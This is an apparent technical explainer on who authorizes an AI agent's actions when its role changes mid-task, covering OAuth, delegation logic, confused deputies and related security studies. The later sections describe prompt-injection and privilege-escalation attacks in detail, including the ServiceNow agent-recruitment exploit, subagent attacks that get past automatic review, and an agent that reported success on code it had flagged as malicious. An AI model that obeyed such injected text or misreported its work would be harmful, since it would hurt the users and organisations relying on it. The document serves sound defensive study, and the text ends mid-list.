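# Whose authority an AI agent acts under when its role changes mid-task

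## Principals, roles and tokens

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The model chooses a tool or an outside service, the program calls it and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Such agents read files, send mail and approve payments, and each action reaches another system that must allow or refuse it. That system checks a credential, which represents permission from a person or organisation. It is usually easy to name who gave an ordinary program permission, but for an agent the answer can change halfway through a task, because the agent may switch to another job, pass the work on or start further agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, identify four parties that may all differ: whoever picks the action, the user who wanted something done, the software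 that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request.

Suppose Alice, a finance manager, asks a report agent to compile the quarterly report. The agent gathers the figures, starts a checking subagent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task) and mails the result to the chief financial officer. Alice and the report agent have separate accounts in the company's systems, and each account gives far more access than the task needs.

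| | Alice | Report agent's own account | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance files | read and write | read | read |
| HR files | read | read | nothing |
| Vendor database | nothing | read | nothing |
| Mail | anyone | inside the company | one message to the chief financial officer |
| Payments | approve up to €10,000 | nothing | nothing |

Alice and the agent each have permissions the other lacks. The agent can read the vendor database, and Alice can approve a payment. Both can read the HR files, so a check on either account, or on both together, would let the agent read them even though it doesn't need them for the quarterly report.

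A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system can represent and limit, and which others can hold to account. Authority is everything a principal may access or bring about. A permission is one allowed operation on one kind of resource, such as reading finance files. A role is a named function, such as planner or reviewer, with a set of permissions.

Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers. In the example, these are Alice, her employer, the report agent, the checking subagent and, in the last layer, the file store and mail server. Alice may want something that her employer's policy forbids, and her employer may give the agent a tool that Alice has no right to use, as it did with the vendor database. The agent is a principal only in a limited sense. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes it as a non-human identity with credentials and permissions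 but no independent intent.

### Identity, authority and instruction

When the report agent opens a file, authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. The caller's instructions arrive separately, usually in ordinary language, and can fail to match its identity or authority.

If the agent logs in with its genuine credentials and reads the HR files, its identity is valid and its account has permission, but nobody asked it to read them. If Alice tells the agent to approve a €4,000 payment, the instruction is genuine and within her authority, but the agent's account cannot approve payments, so the agent cannot carry out the instruction unless she also passes that authority on. An invoice among the finance files may contain an instruction to forward the ledger to an outside address. This is prompt injection, an instruction from an outsider who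 has no authority to give it. An agent that obeys becomes a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its own authority.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates influence from authority in this last case. The agent may take facts for the report from a document it retrieves, and it may use a trusted directory to determine which address belongs to the chief financial officer, but the presence of either text in its context does not authorize a wider disclosure.

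Alice's request is legitimate, but it doesn't specify a folder, mail server or time limit. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such a request a mission and distinguishes it from authorization. A planning step turns the mission into specific access requests, and the agent then applies for that access. The draft doesn't cover how to do the planning. This is a large omission, because a poor translation can produce a valid credential for the wrong files.

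The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is stricter about confirmations. If the report agent shows Alice a box that says "Send to the CFO?" and she clicks yes, the click alone does not authorize anything. The server that issues credentials has to turn it into a grant that other systems can verify. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

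### Impersonation and delegation

When the agent does act for Alice, its requests to the file store may or may not be distinguishable from hers. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. In impersonation, the agent receives Alice's rights within some defined context and can't be distinguished from her there, so the access log shows "Alice". In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and is understood to be acting as her representative, so the log can show both names. The report agent does neither when it works from its own account, because it is then acting directly on its own behalf.

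In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), impersonation corresponds to full delegation, in which the agent acts for a person without constraints. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, allow impersonation with a narrow scope, a short life or a single use, so a credential could let the agent read one folder for ten minutes while showing only Alice's name. Another credential could name both Alice and the agent and permit everything Alice can do. Narrow authority limits the damage an agent can cause, and separate identities let someone establish afterwards which party caused it, so neither can replace the other.

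In practice, agents often impersonate users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the examples of screen scraping and browser use, in which the agent works through the same web pages as the user and the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user.

### How OAuth issues a token

Most of the alternatives build on OAuth, a protocol for giving a program limited access to someone's data. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that OAuth was meant to stop people from giving their passwords to other companies' programs. A program given a password had to store it, could reach far more than it needed, and kept its access until the user changed the password, which cut off every other program too. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that the program shows to a service to get access. The 2012 version is still the standard. *The OAuth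 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft meant to replace it, incorporates later security fixes.

Both versions have four parties. The user, or resource owner, is Alice. The client is the program that wants access, here the report agent. The authorization server issues access tokens after checking who asks and what the user approved. The resource server holds the data, in this case the finance file store. A token then comes about as follows:

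1. The report agent sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with a request for a scope, the list of operations that the token should permit. The agent asks to read finance files.
2. The authorization server has Alice log in, shows her which client wants what, and asks for her consent. Her password never reaches the agent. Her browser returns to the agent with a temporary code.
3. The agent presents the code to the authorization server and proves its own identity with its own credentials.
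4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token, possibly with a smaller scope than the agent requested. It also sets the audience, meaning the service for which the token is valid, and the expiry. A lifetime of 1,800 seconds gives the agent half an hour.
5. The agent sends the token to the file store along with its request.
6. The file store validates the token, either by checking a signature or by looking it up with the authorization server. If the audience, scope and expiry all fit the request, the file store serves the file. Otherwise it refuses.

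Alice may write to the finance files, but this token only lets the agent read them. This fits Hardt and colleagues' recommendation that a client should normally get fewer privileges than the user who approves it. They also prefer each token to cover only one resource server, so the agent should obtain a second token for the mail server. According to Jones and colleagues, a client that lists several scopes and several services in one request is asking for every scope at every service. A combined token for "read" and "send" at the file store and the mail server would therefore let the agent read Alice's mail as well.

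A token's scope can allow more than the task requires. OAuth defines no scope values and leaves them to each authorization server or to extensions. If the company's server offers only a general scope for sending mail, the token for one message to the chief financial officer can be used to send a message to anyone. Anyone who holds a copy of a bearer token can use it, so when a subagent uses its parent's bearer token, its requests to the file store are indistinguishable from the parent's. Other tokens work only if the sender also proves it knows a particular secret.

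In the client credentials grant, an agent acting on its own behalf skips the first two steps. It authenticates with its own credentials and receives a token for access that someone arranged beforehand.

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth, applied to agents without modification, pushes developers into either replaying the user's own token, which is impersonation, or using broad static API keys, which are secrets that identify a program and seldom change. In the paper's view, both practices destroy accountability. This criticism applies to deployments that skip step 3 and let the agent use the user's existing token. It applies less well where the agent registers as its own client, since Kasselman and colleagues use existing OAuth specifications to identify both the agent and the user in one token.

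*Bounded Agents* raises a harder problem with timing. When the authorization server issues a token, it decides whether this client may act for this user on this resource. The token does not restrict combinations of permitted operations or take into account what the agent has already done. An agent that is allowed to read the ledger and to send mail can therefore send the ledger to the wrong person.

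### Five ways a role can change

The agent may change roles a minute after it receives the token. There are five such changes to distinguish, and for each the practical question is which credential, instructions and memory carry over. Memory here means the earlier text and results still available to the model.

The report agent may stop acting for Alice and start acting on its own account, for example if it mails the report and then begins a nightly job matching invoices against the vendor database. Its credential has to change, because Alice could not have granted access to that database. Kasselman and colleagues accordingly specify the six-step flow for access that a user delegates and client credentials for access that belongs to the agent. The agent's instructions now come from the company that set up the job, but the figures it read for Alice stay in the conversation unless the software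 starts a new one. A resource server can also wrongly treat a client as a user. Hardt and colleagues describe a malicious client that registers under an identifier matching a real user's. If the server does not distinguish a client's token from a user's, it may give the client access to that user's files.

A less noticeable change occurs when the agent keeps working for Alice but changes function, from planner to writer or from writer to sender. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the main conversation stays read-only while the agent gathers context for a plan, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The user and the agent's memory stay the same. The instructions and available tools change with the function, but the token often does not. If the report agent got its mail token at the start, it could send mail the whole time it was only supposed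 to be collecting figures.

In a handoff, the conversation moves to another agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, explains that the new agent sees the entire previous conversation by default, unless the developer adds a filter. Docker's *Handoff Tool* follows the same pattern among agents defined in one configuration file, and the receiving agent continues directly with the user. Suppose Alice asks a follow-up question about salaries and the report agent hands her over to an HR agent. The HR agent receives her earlier instructions in the history, alongside its own. It also receives the finance figures, even if its account has no access to finance files, because no request goes to the file store that could be refused. The developer decides separately which token the HR agent uses, and forgetting to do so may leave the old one in place.

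Starting a subagent is close to the reverse, because the parent stays in charge. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends calling a specialist as a tool when the main agent should remain responsible for the final answer. In Claude Code, a subagent has its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first. Anthropic explains that the subagent's conversation starts fresh unless it is a fork, and that only its final message returns to the parent. The built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, though most have fewer tools, and developers can restrict the tools of subagents they define themselves. A subagent may therefore have all of the parent's authority unless someone restricts it, even though it receives little of the parent's memory. The checking subagent, for example, needs to read finance files but has no reason to send mail. Zhou and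 Zhang, who use a similar report-and-review example, add that showing the draft to a reviewing agent is already a disclosure, and the parent needs authority for it.

Finally, a second person may begin using the same agent. The chief financial officer reads the report and asks the agent to explain one of the figures. The agent now needs a grant from the chief financial officer, because if it used Alice's token it would be answering the officer's question with Alice's rights. Alice's instructions about what to leave out were for her task and may not suit this one. Zhou and Zhang note that tasks sharing one model can differ in identity and grants, so the software around the model has to keep them separate. Memory is the hardest part to separate. If a junior colleague without access to the finance files had asked the question instead, the file store would have refused a request made with that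 colleague's token, but the agent could still have repeated a number it had already read for Alice.

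## How to work out whose authority an action carries

When the report agent asks the file store for the ledger, the request could carry Alice's authority, the agent's own, or some combination of the two. Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation faced the same problem around 1990, when people logged in to workstations that then made requests to other machines for them. They developed a small logic to solve it. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a working system built with the logic, and *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) sets out the mathematics. The logic establishes which principal a request comes from. Someone still has to decide what that principal may do, and the possible rules give very different results for Alice.

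### Speaking for, quoting and acting for

Principals in this logic make statements. "Alice says s" means that a system may proceed as though Alice had made the statement s, which can be a request such as "read the ledger".

A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if any statement by A also counts as a statement by B. For example, the key that signs Alice's messages speaks for Alice. If Alice says that the agent speaks for her, then it does, and she has given it all her authority, including the authority to approve payments. Lampson and colleagues mention weaker versions, such as "speaks for reads", which covers only requests to read.

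If B says that A says s, then "B quoting A", written B|A, says s. This doesn't prove that A said s, because B could be mistaken or lying. An agent that forwards a request "from Alice" without evidence that she made it is only quoting her.

"A as R" means A acting in role R. Formally, it is A quoting R, and it is weaker than A. Alice can therefore always act as a reporter, but a program that receives only "Alice as Reporter" cannot recover her other powers unless it also kept her original credential. This exception matters when an agent changes role within a session.

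B for A is B acting on behalf of A, who has delegated to B. Both must consent, because both contribute to what B for A says. The file store can derive that the report agent is acting for Alice as follows, with ∧ meaning "and":

1. Alice says (Agent|Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice). Alice delegates to the agent.
2. Agent|Alice says (Agent|Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice). The agent accepts.
3. (Alice ∧ Agent|Alice) says (Agent|Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice). This combines 1 and 2, since A ∧ B says whatever A and B both say.
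4. (Alice ∧ Agent|Alice) ⇒ Agent for Alice. This is an axiom.
5. Agent|Alice ⇒ Agent for Alice. This follows from 3 and 4, because a principal that speaks for another can pass that right on.
6. Agent says Alice says "read the ledger". The agent makes its request.
7. Agent for Alice says "read the ledger". This follows from 5 and 6.

Step 6 is the weak step for an AI agent. Once Alice has delegated, step 7 follows whenever the agent attributes a request to her, even if the request came from text in an invoice. Abadi and colleagues describe B as making the request "possibly after some checking" that it is reasonable, but in an AI agent a language model would do that checking. Surapani and colleagues therefore want systems to keep two graphs, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of content came from, and to consult both before allowing a tool call.

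The file store then compares "Agent for Alice" with its access list. This comparison can take exponential time in general, so Abadi and colleagues restrict the form of the entries. A chain then matches an entry only if both have the same length and each member matches the one in the same position. The checking subagent makes requests as "Checker for Agent for Alice", which an entry for "Agent for Alice" doesn't cover. To allow its requests, someone has to list the longer chain or write an entry that allows repeated delegation within a group. Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, report an implementation with roles and delegations that was efficient enough for a substantial user community.

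### Four rules for the same request

The calculus doesn't fix what "Agent for Alice" may do. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention", which the owners of resources express in their access lists. Four simple policies are possible. Let U be the user's permissions, G the agent's own and T what the task grant allows. With the accounts from the example, they give:

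| | User only (U) | Agent only (G) | Union (U ∪ G) | Intersection, narrowed by the task (U ∩ G ∩ T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance files | read and write | read | read and write | read |
| HR files | read | read | read | nothing |
| Vendor database | nothing | read | read | nothing |
| Mail | anyone | inside the company | anyone | one message to the chief financial officer |
| Payments | approve up to €10,000 | nothing | approve up to €10,000 | nothing |

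Under the agent-only rule, Alice can read the vendor database through the agent, even though the database would refuse her directly. When she asks the agent for a supplier's bank details, the database checks only the agent's account, which has permission to read them, and the agent includes the details in its reply.

The user-only rule stops this, but it also lets the agent approve payments up to €10,000, although the company gave the agent's own account no payment rights. A prompt injection in one invoice could be enough to make the agent approve a payment. The rule is the simplest form of delegation that Abadi and colleagues describe, in which a service grants the delegate whatever it would have granted the user.

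Combining the two accounts' permissions has both faults and adds a third. The agent's account can read the vendor database but can't send mail outside the company, and Alice can send mail anywhere but can't read the database. An agent with both sets of permissions can mail the vendor data to an outsider.

The intersection U ∩ G excludes the vendor database and payments but still includes the HR files and mail to anyone in the company. Only the task grant, T, excludes those. If the token has only a general scope for sending mail, T allows mail to anyone, and the limit on the agent's account narrows that only to anyone inside the company.

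Intersecting permissions can also block useful work. If the quarterly report needed total spending on vendors, the agent could not compute it for Alice, even if the company were willing to let her see the total. Abadi and colleagues allow for such cases. In their example, a file server lets a trusted machine read files that the user may only execute, because the machine will run the files without showing them to her. This requires a guarantee that the machine won't disclose the contents, which is impossible with a model open to prompt injection. A fixed program that returns only the total would be a better candidate for the extra permission.

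### What deployed platforms document

GitHub and Microsoft both document that an app acting on a user's behalf has only the permissions that the app and the user share. On GitHub, if the app can reach repositories A and B and the user can reach B and C, the app's user access token reaches only B. The developer can also restrict the token to a single repository, which comes close to a task grant. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* calls this shared set the "least privileged intersection" of the permissions the app received through consent and the signed-in user's privileges.

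Microsoft applies this in Entra Agent ID, its identity service for AI agents. An agent with delegated permission to schedule Alice's meetings can manage only her calendar. An agent that runs autonomously follows the agent-only rule and uses its own application permissions.

The platforms therefore use two of the four rules, and developers choose between them when they decide how the agent logs in. If a developer sets up the report agent for unattended work and later lets employees chat with it without changing the login, each of those employees gains access to the vendor database through the agent. Consent on these platforms also normally applies to the whole app rather than to one task, so unless someone narrows it further, the report agent could still read the HR files while it compiles Alice's report.

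### Delegation as a graph

A token fixes permissions in advance, whereas *Overlaying Governance* proposes recalculating them at every request from a graph of current relationships. Besides full delegation, the paper defines scoped delegation, which covers only some of the user's actions or resources, and conditional delegation, which holds only while a condition is true, such as the agent running in a certain region. Other types set a time limit, cap the number of onward delegations, or require approval by several people.

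The paper stores the relationships in OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine. For the report agent, the graph might contain these edges:

- Alice has delegated to the report agent until 18:00.
- The report agent is running in session 1.
- Session 1 belongs to the scope "quarterly report". A scope here is a set of resources and not a list of operations, as it is in OAuth.
- The finance folder belongs to the same scope.
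- Alice may view the finance folder.

When the agent asks to view the folder, the engine computes two sets. One contains every agent with an active session in the folder's scope. The other contains every agent reachable through delegation edges from the people who may view the folder. The report agent is in both sets, so it gets access. Alice may also view the HR folder, but the agent has no session in that folder's scope, so the engine denies access. No delegation path connects the agent to the vendor database, because Alice can't read it. At 18:00 Alice's delegation expires, and the next check fails.

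*Overlaying Governance* proves that an agent gets a permission only if some human holds it, a valid chain of delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has a session in a matching scope. It also proves that adding agents does not change what humans can access. These guarantees help only if every action passes through a component that checks the graph.

In terms of the four rules, the framework allows an action only if both the user's permissions and the scope allow it, and it doesn't consider the agent's own permissions. Alice may write to the finance files, and the same delegation edge covers both viewing and editing, so the agent could edit the ledger unless a condition on the edge prevents it. The paper leaves a formal treatment of how authority narrows along a chain to future work.

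The evaluation measured speed on synthetic versions of a document-sharing system and a workplace chat system, the largest with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, at most about 1.3 times as long as in the same system without agents. The mean rose by a factor of up to 2.2, so a minority of checks became much slower. The median time to add a delegation and a session was between 4 and 10 milliseconds. These times suggest that checking before every action is practical. They are only weak evidence about security in use, because the tests involved no language models or attacks, and an agent's delegation could pass through at most two further agents.

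### One agent for several users, or for none

Suppose Alice and a junior colleague without access to the finance files have both delegated to the same report agent, and the colleague asks it about the ledger. The check in *Overlaying Governance* tests whether the agent may access the folder, and it succeeds if any delegation chain to the agent starts with an authorized human. Alice is authorized, so the colleague gets an answer based on Alice's rights. Within its scope, the agent has the union of its users' permissions. A separate agent identity for each user would prevent this, because no chain would lead from Alice to the colleague's copy of the agent.

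The 1993 calculus treats "Agent for Alice" and "Agent for Colleague" as different principals. Similarly, when an organisation installs an app, GitHub requires each member to authorize it before it can act for that member. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegations can merge as well as branch. A checking subagent might take work from one agent acting for Alice and another acting for the colleague, and it would have to keep the two chains of delegation separate for every request.

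In a shared conversation, a reply can safely include only what all its readers may see. If Alice asks her question in a channel that the colleague also reads, the agent may fetch the ledger for her but shouldn't post the figures there, because nothing in the finance files is open to everyone in the channel. The calculus doesn't supply this rule, because it deals with who makes a request and not with who sees the reply. It treats "Agent for (Alice ∧ Colleague)" as stronger than the agent acting for either of them alone, just as a document carries more authority when two people have signed it.

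With no user present, U is missing from the formula. Lampson and colleagues had this problem with batch jobs, because their delegations lasted only about 30 minutes and renewal stopped after the user logged out. They suggested an always-available program that would renew the credentials a user had selected, but wrote that they had not worked out the details. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* advises against delegated access for most automation without a signed-in user and suggests application-only access instead.

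That advice suits the nightly job that matches invoices against the vendor database, because the job belongs to the company. Its authority is G ∩ T, which here lets it read the finance files and the vendor database. If Alice schedules her report to run every quarter while she is away, the work is still hers, and running it from the agent's account would bring back the agent-only rule. Instead, the system would have to look up her current permissions for each run and include them in the intersection.

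*Overlaying Governance* has the opposite problem because it requires a human at the start of every chain. The company would have to name an employee with access to the vendor database as the delegator for the nightly job. If that employee moved to another department and lost access, the job would fail.

### When the employer forbids what the user allows

Suppose the company bars agents from mailing quarterly figures before the board has approved them. Alice wants the report sent today, her account and the agent's both permit the message, and the task grant includes it. A fourth set, O, contains what the employer allows agents to do. The effective authority becomes U ∩ G ∩ T ∩ O, which excludes the message to the chief financial officer until the board approves the figures. Alice's consent can widen T but has no effect on O. The employer can't override her limits either. Even if it gives the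 agent a tool for the vendor database, the intersection still excludes the database from her task.

In the calculus, an access list can express such a veto by requiring a joint signature. With the entry "Employer ∧ (Agent for Alice)", a request the agent makes for Alice succeeds only if the employer makes it too.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID has a fixed limit of this kind. It blocks certain high-risk permissions for agents, including full control over all user accounts, and even an administrator cannot consent to them. Agents also can't hold roles such as Global Administrator. Microsoft describes the remaining roles as lower-privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which cover an organisation's mail and shared files. An employer that wants a tighter limit has to set one itself.

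## The confused deputy

The report agent can do for Alice only what her permissions, its own permissions and the task grant all allow, but a request within those limits may still come from someone else. An agent that carries out such a request becomes a confused deputy. The problem is older than AI agents, and in the original case every permission check returned the correct result.

### Hardy's compiler

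*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes a failure that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The failure involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler collected statistics about its use and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.
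3. Anyone who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.
4. Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened it. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

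The operating system's check was correct, because the compiler did have permission to write there. The compiler was also right to accept the name, since users had good reasons to send output to other directories. Hardy considers several extra checks and rejects them. The compiler could not refuse every name in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to a file there. Refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare added the permission for the statistics file. To notice the problem then, someone would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file.

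Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using. The intersection rule would have protected the billing records, because the user had no right to write to them. But the user had no right to write to the statistics file either, so the rule would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics.

Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. A request to open the billing file under the user's authority would then fail. The call soon proved too limited, because some programs needed more than two authorities and some authorities had nothing to do with files.

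*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a certain right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right as a result. This is too broad, because all four conditions also hold when the compiler writes its statistics. The user can't write to that file, but the compiler can, and does because the user ran it. The only difference from the confused case is that Tymshare granted the permission for statistics, not for debugging output. A definition therefore has to include the purpose of a permission, which is much harder to establish for an agent than for a compiler.

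### Ambient authority and capabilities

Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises by naming a resource, without specifying which permission it is using. The compiler had ambient authority over SYSX. When it named the billing file, the operating system checked all the compiler's permissions and found one that allowed the access.

An access list doesn't help, because it records who may use a file, and the compiler was on the list. The entry is the same whether the compiler is writing statistics or a user's debugging output. A system can add roles to the list, as Tymshare's fix did in effect, but then every program has to select the right role for every request.

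A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants specific rights to it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has a capability for the statistics file and no general permission for the directory. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. The user can't pass one for the billing file because they don't have one, and the file's name alone doesn't give access. The compiler no longer needs to check names, because each capability it receives already includes the user's rights to that file.

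Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, and reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. He also warns that systems that added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. The same could easily happen with agents. If the report agent receives a reference to the finance folder but stays logged in to its own account, it can still open the HR files by name.

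### Injected text that reaches the agent's permissions

For an agent, the equivalent of the user's file name is often a sentence in a document. Surapani and colleagues list three differences from the operating-system case: a model's decision is probabilistic and depends on its prompt; authority is spread over people, companies, agents and services; and the hostile request arrives inside content instead of as an explicit call to the program.

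*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent uses its own permissions to access something that the user who gave it the task isn't allowed to access. This definition is closer to Hardy's case. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent reads them from a database that is closed to the employee. The intersection rule prevents this.

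Checking the permissions of both the user and the agent doesn't prevent every attack through injected text. Suppose an agent working for Alice reads an invoice that contains an instruction to mail the ledger to a junior colleague who has no access to the finance files. Alice and the agent are both allowed to read the ledger and write to the colleague, so both accounts pass the check, although Alice never wanted the message sent. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes this uncertainty about what the principal intended from the traditional problem, where it is unclear which principal the deputy serves.

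How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that attacks placed in content that agents read succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 58.1% against GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's agent toolkit, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro in Google's, and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's. One of the most effective attacks, which changed the recipient of an email, succeeded in up to 88.2% of cases. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks. Attacks on an open model with 120 billion parameters succeeded only 30.9% of the time, partly because the model could not keep enough text in context and missed the injected instructions.

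*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarizes a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%. The test environment blocked these attempts from having any real effect. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The injection's wording also mattered, with Mistral Large attempting the action in 3% of trials when the injection was crude and in 46% when it appeared to be part of the task.

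### Borrowing authority from another agent

A program with few permissions can also get a more privileged one to act for it. This was already a problem on phones. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an Android app that had no permission to read the phone's location but obtained it through the system settings app. An AI agent can make this kind of request to another agent in an ordinary sentence.

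Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal support tickets. ServiceNow's agents can find and recruit each other when they cannot finish a task alone. Costello created a user who could write tickets but could not read anyone else's, and put an instruction in the description of a new ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to categorize that ticket. This agent's job was to read and summarize tickets, so it recruited a second agent that could also change records. Together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

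ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout, but it did not change the agents' permissions. By default, the agents run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator, so both were allowed to read the confidential ticket. The first agent's narrow task did not limit the second agent's permissions.

The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November and quoted Costello as saying that it was expected behaviour under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI. ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The platform supported discovery with both ServiceNow's own model and an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft. AppOmni showed that the attack is possible but gave no success rate. It recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person approve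 powerful actions.

Experiments give a better idea of how often such attacks succeed. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, by asking each system to open a file or web page that an attacker controlled. The content resembled the status messages that agents send one another. The agent that opened it reported back to an orchestrator, the part of the system that assigns work, and the orchestrator then had the attacker's program run. In the main web-page test, this happened in 45% to 64% of runs, averaged over the models, depending on the framework and type of orchestrator. Three older kinds of prompt injection almost never worked.

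The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when the researchers asked it to directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of the web-page runs. An individual model's refusals are therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave when one agent acts on another's report. In several runs with Crew AI, the coding agent noticed that the program was malicious and wrote a warning into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the program.

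All four models are now old. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest comparable test on newer models, covering six coding agents. Developers train models to give a user's messages more weight than text from files or tools. But when a main agent starts a subagent, the surrounding software usually presents the subagent's task as a message from the user. If the main agent took that task from an attacker's file, the subagent receives the attacker's text with the authority of a user's message. In the terms of the 1993 calculus, the main agent is only quoting a file, but the subagent receives the statement as if Alice had made it.

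In one comparison, GPT-5.5 identified the danger in a request to start a server with an obvious back door and refused. When a subagent running on the same model received the same request as a user message, it started the server.

He and colleagues then tried to achieve 13 harmful outcomes, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, with up to ten attempts at each. The attacker controlled only files in the project the agent was setting up, and the malicious code was in plain, readable text. Three older attacks served as a baseline. Some of the products also have an automatic review, in which another model approves or blocks each action.

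| Agent and model | Outcomes achieved by older attacks | Success per attempt through a subagent | The same with automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | no such review |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | no such review |
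| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | no such review |

The attacks achieved all 13 outcomes on all six products when they went through subagents. An outcome counted as achieved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so the rates per attempt are more informative. The researchers had to prepare different material for Claude Code, which was more likely to treat direct instructions to delegate as suspicious. Automatic review blocked all the older attacks but didn't prevent any of the 13 outcomes when the attacks used a subagent. In one case, the reviewing model rated the action as high risk but approved it because the user appeared to have requested it.

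In this study, the attacker's text gained authority without the subagents needing more permissions than their parents. Checking that a subagent has no more access than its parent would therefore not have detected the attack.

Wang and Mannby (2026) later tested the effect of delegating to a weaker model in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. They planted forged records among a set of files and asked 180 questions about them. In Claude Code, Opus 5 gave the forged answer once when it read the files itself, and 75 times when it had to rely on a subagent running the cheaper Haiku 4.5. With a second Opus 5 as the subagent, it never gave the forged answer. In Codex, with a different forgery, the number of forged answers rose from 0 to 44 when GPT-5.6 delegated to a weaker version.

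This seems to have happened partly because the weaker model's summary left out signs of forgery. Opus 5 noticed the missing provenance every time it opened the forged file, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. Even without a subagent, one simple forged correction fooled GPT-5.6 in 172 of 180 cases. But the models resisted explicit injected instructions in every configuration, and the attack did not work in a code repository, where the original was easy to check.

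Neither 2026 study repeats the 2025 attack exactly, and Wang and Mannby measured wrong answers, not unauthorized actions. Both studies still found that content a model rejects when reading it directly can succeed through another agent. The newest models tested were Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

### Reused consent and forwarded tokens

A proxy server can become a confused deputy even when no model makes a mistake. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. An MCP server offers tools or data to agents, and an MCP proxy server passes their requests on to another company's service.

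Suppose the report agent uses a proxy to reach an online accounting service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker could exploit the consent that Alice gave. The attack requires four conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier at the accounting service, whichever agent is connecting.
- New client programs can register themselves with the proxy.
- The accounting service's authorization server stores a cookie in Alice's browser after she consents, so that it needn't ask her again.
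- The proxy does not ask her to approve each client separately.

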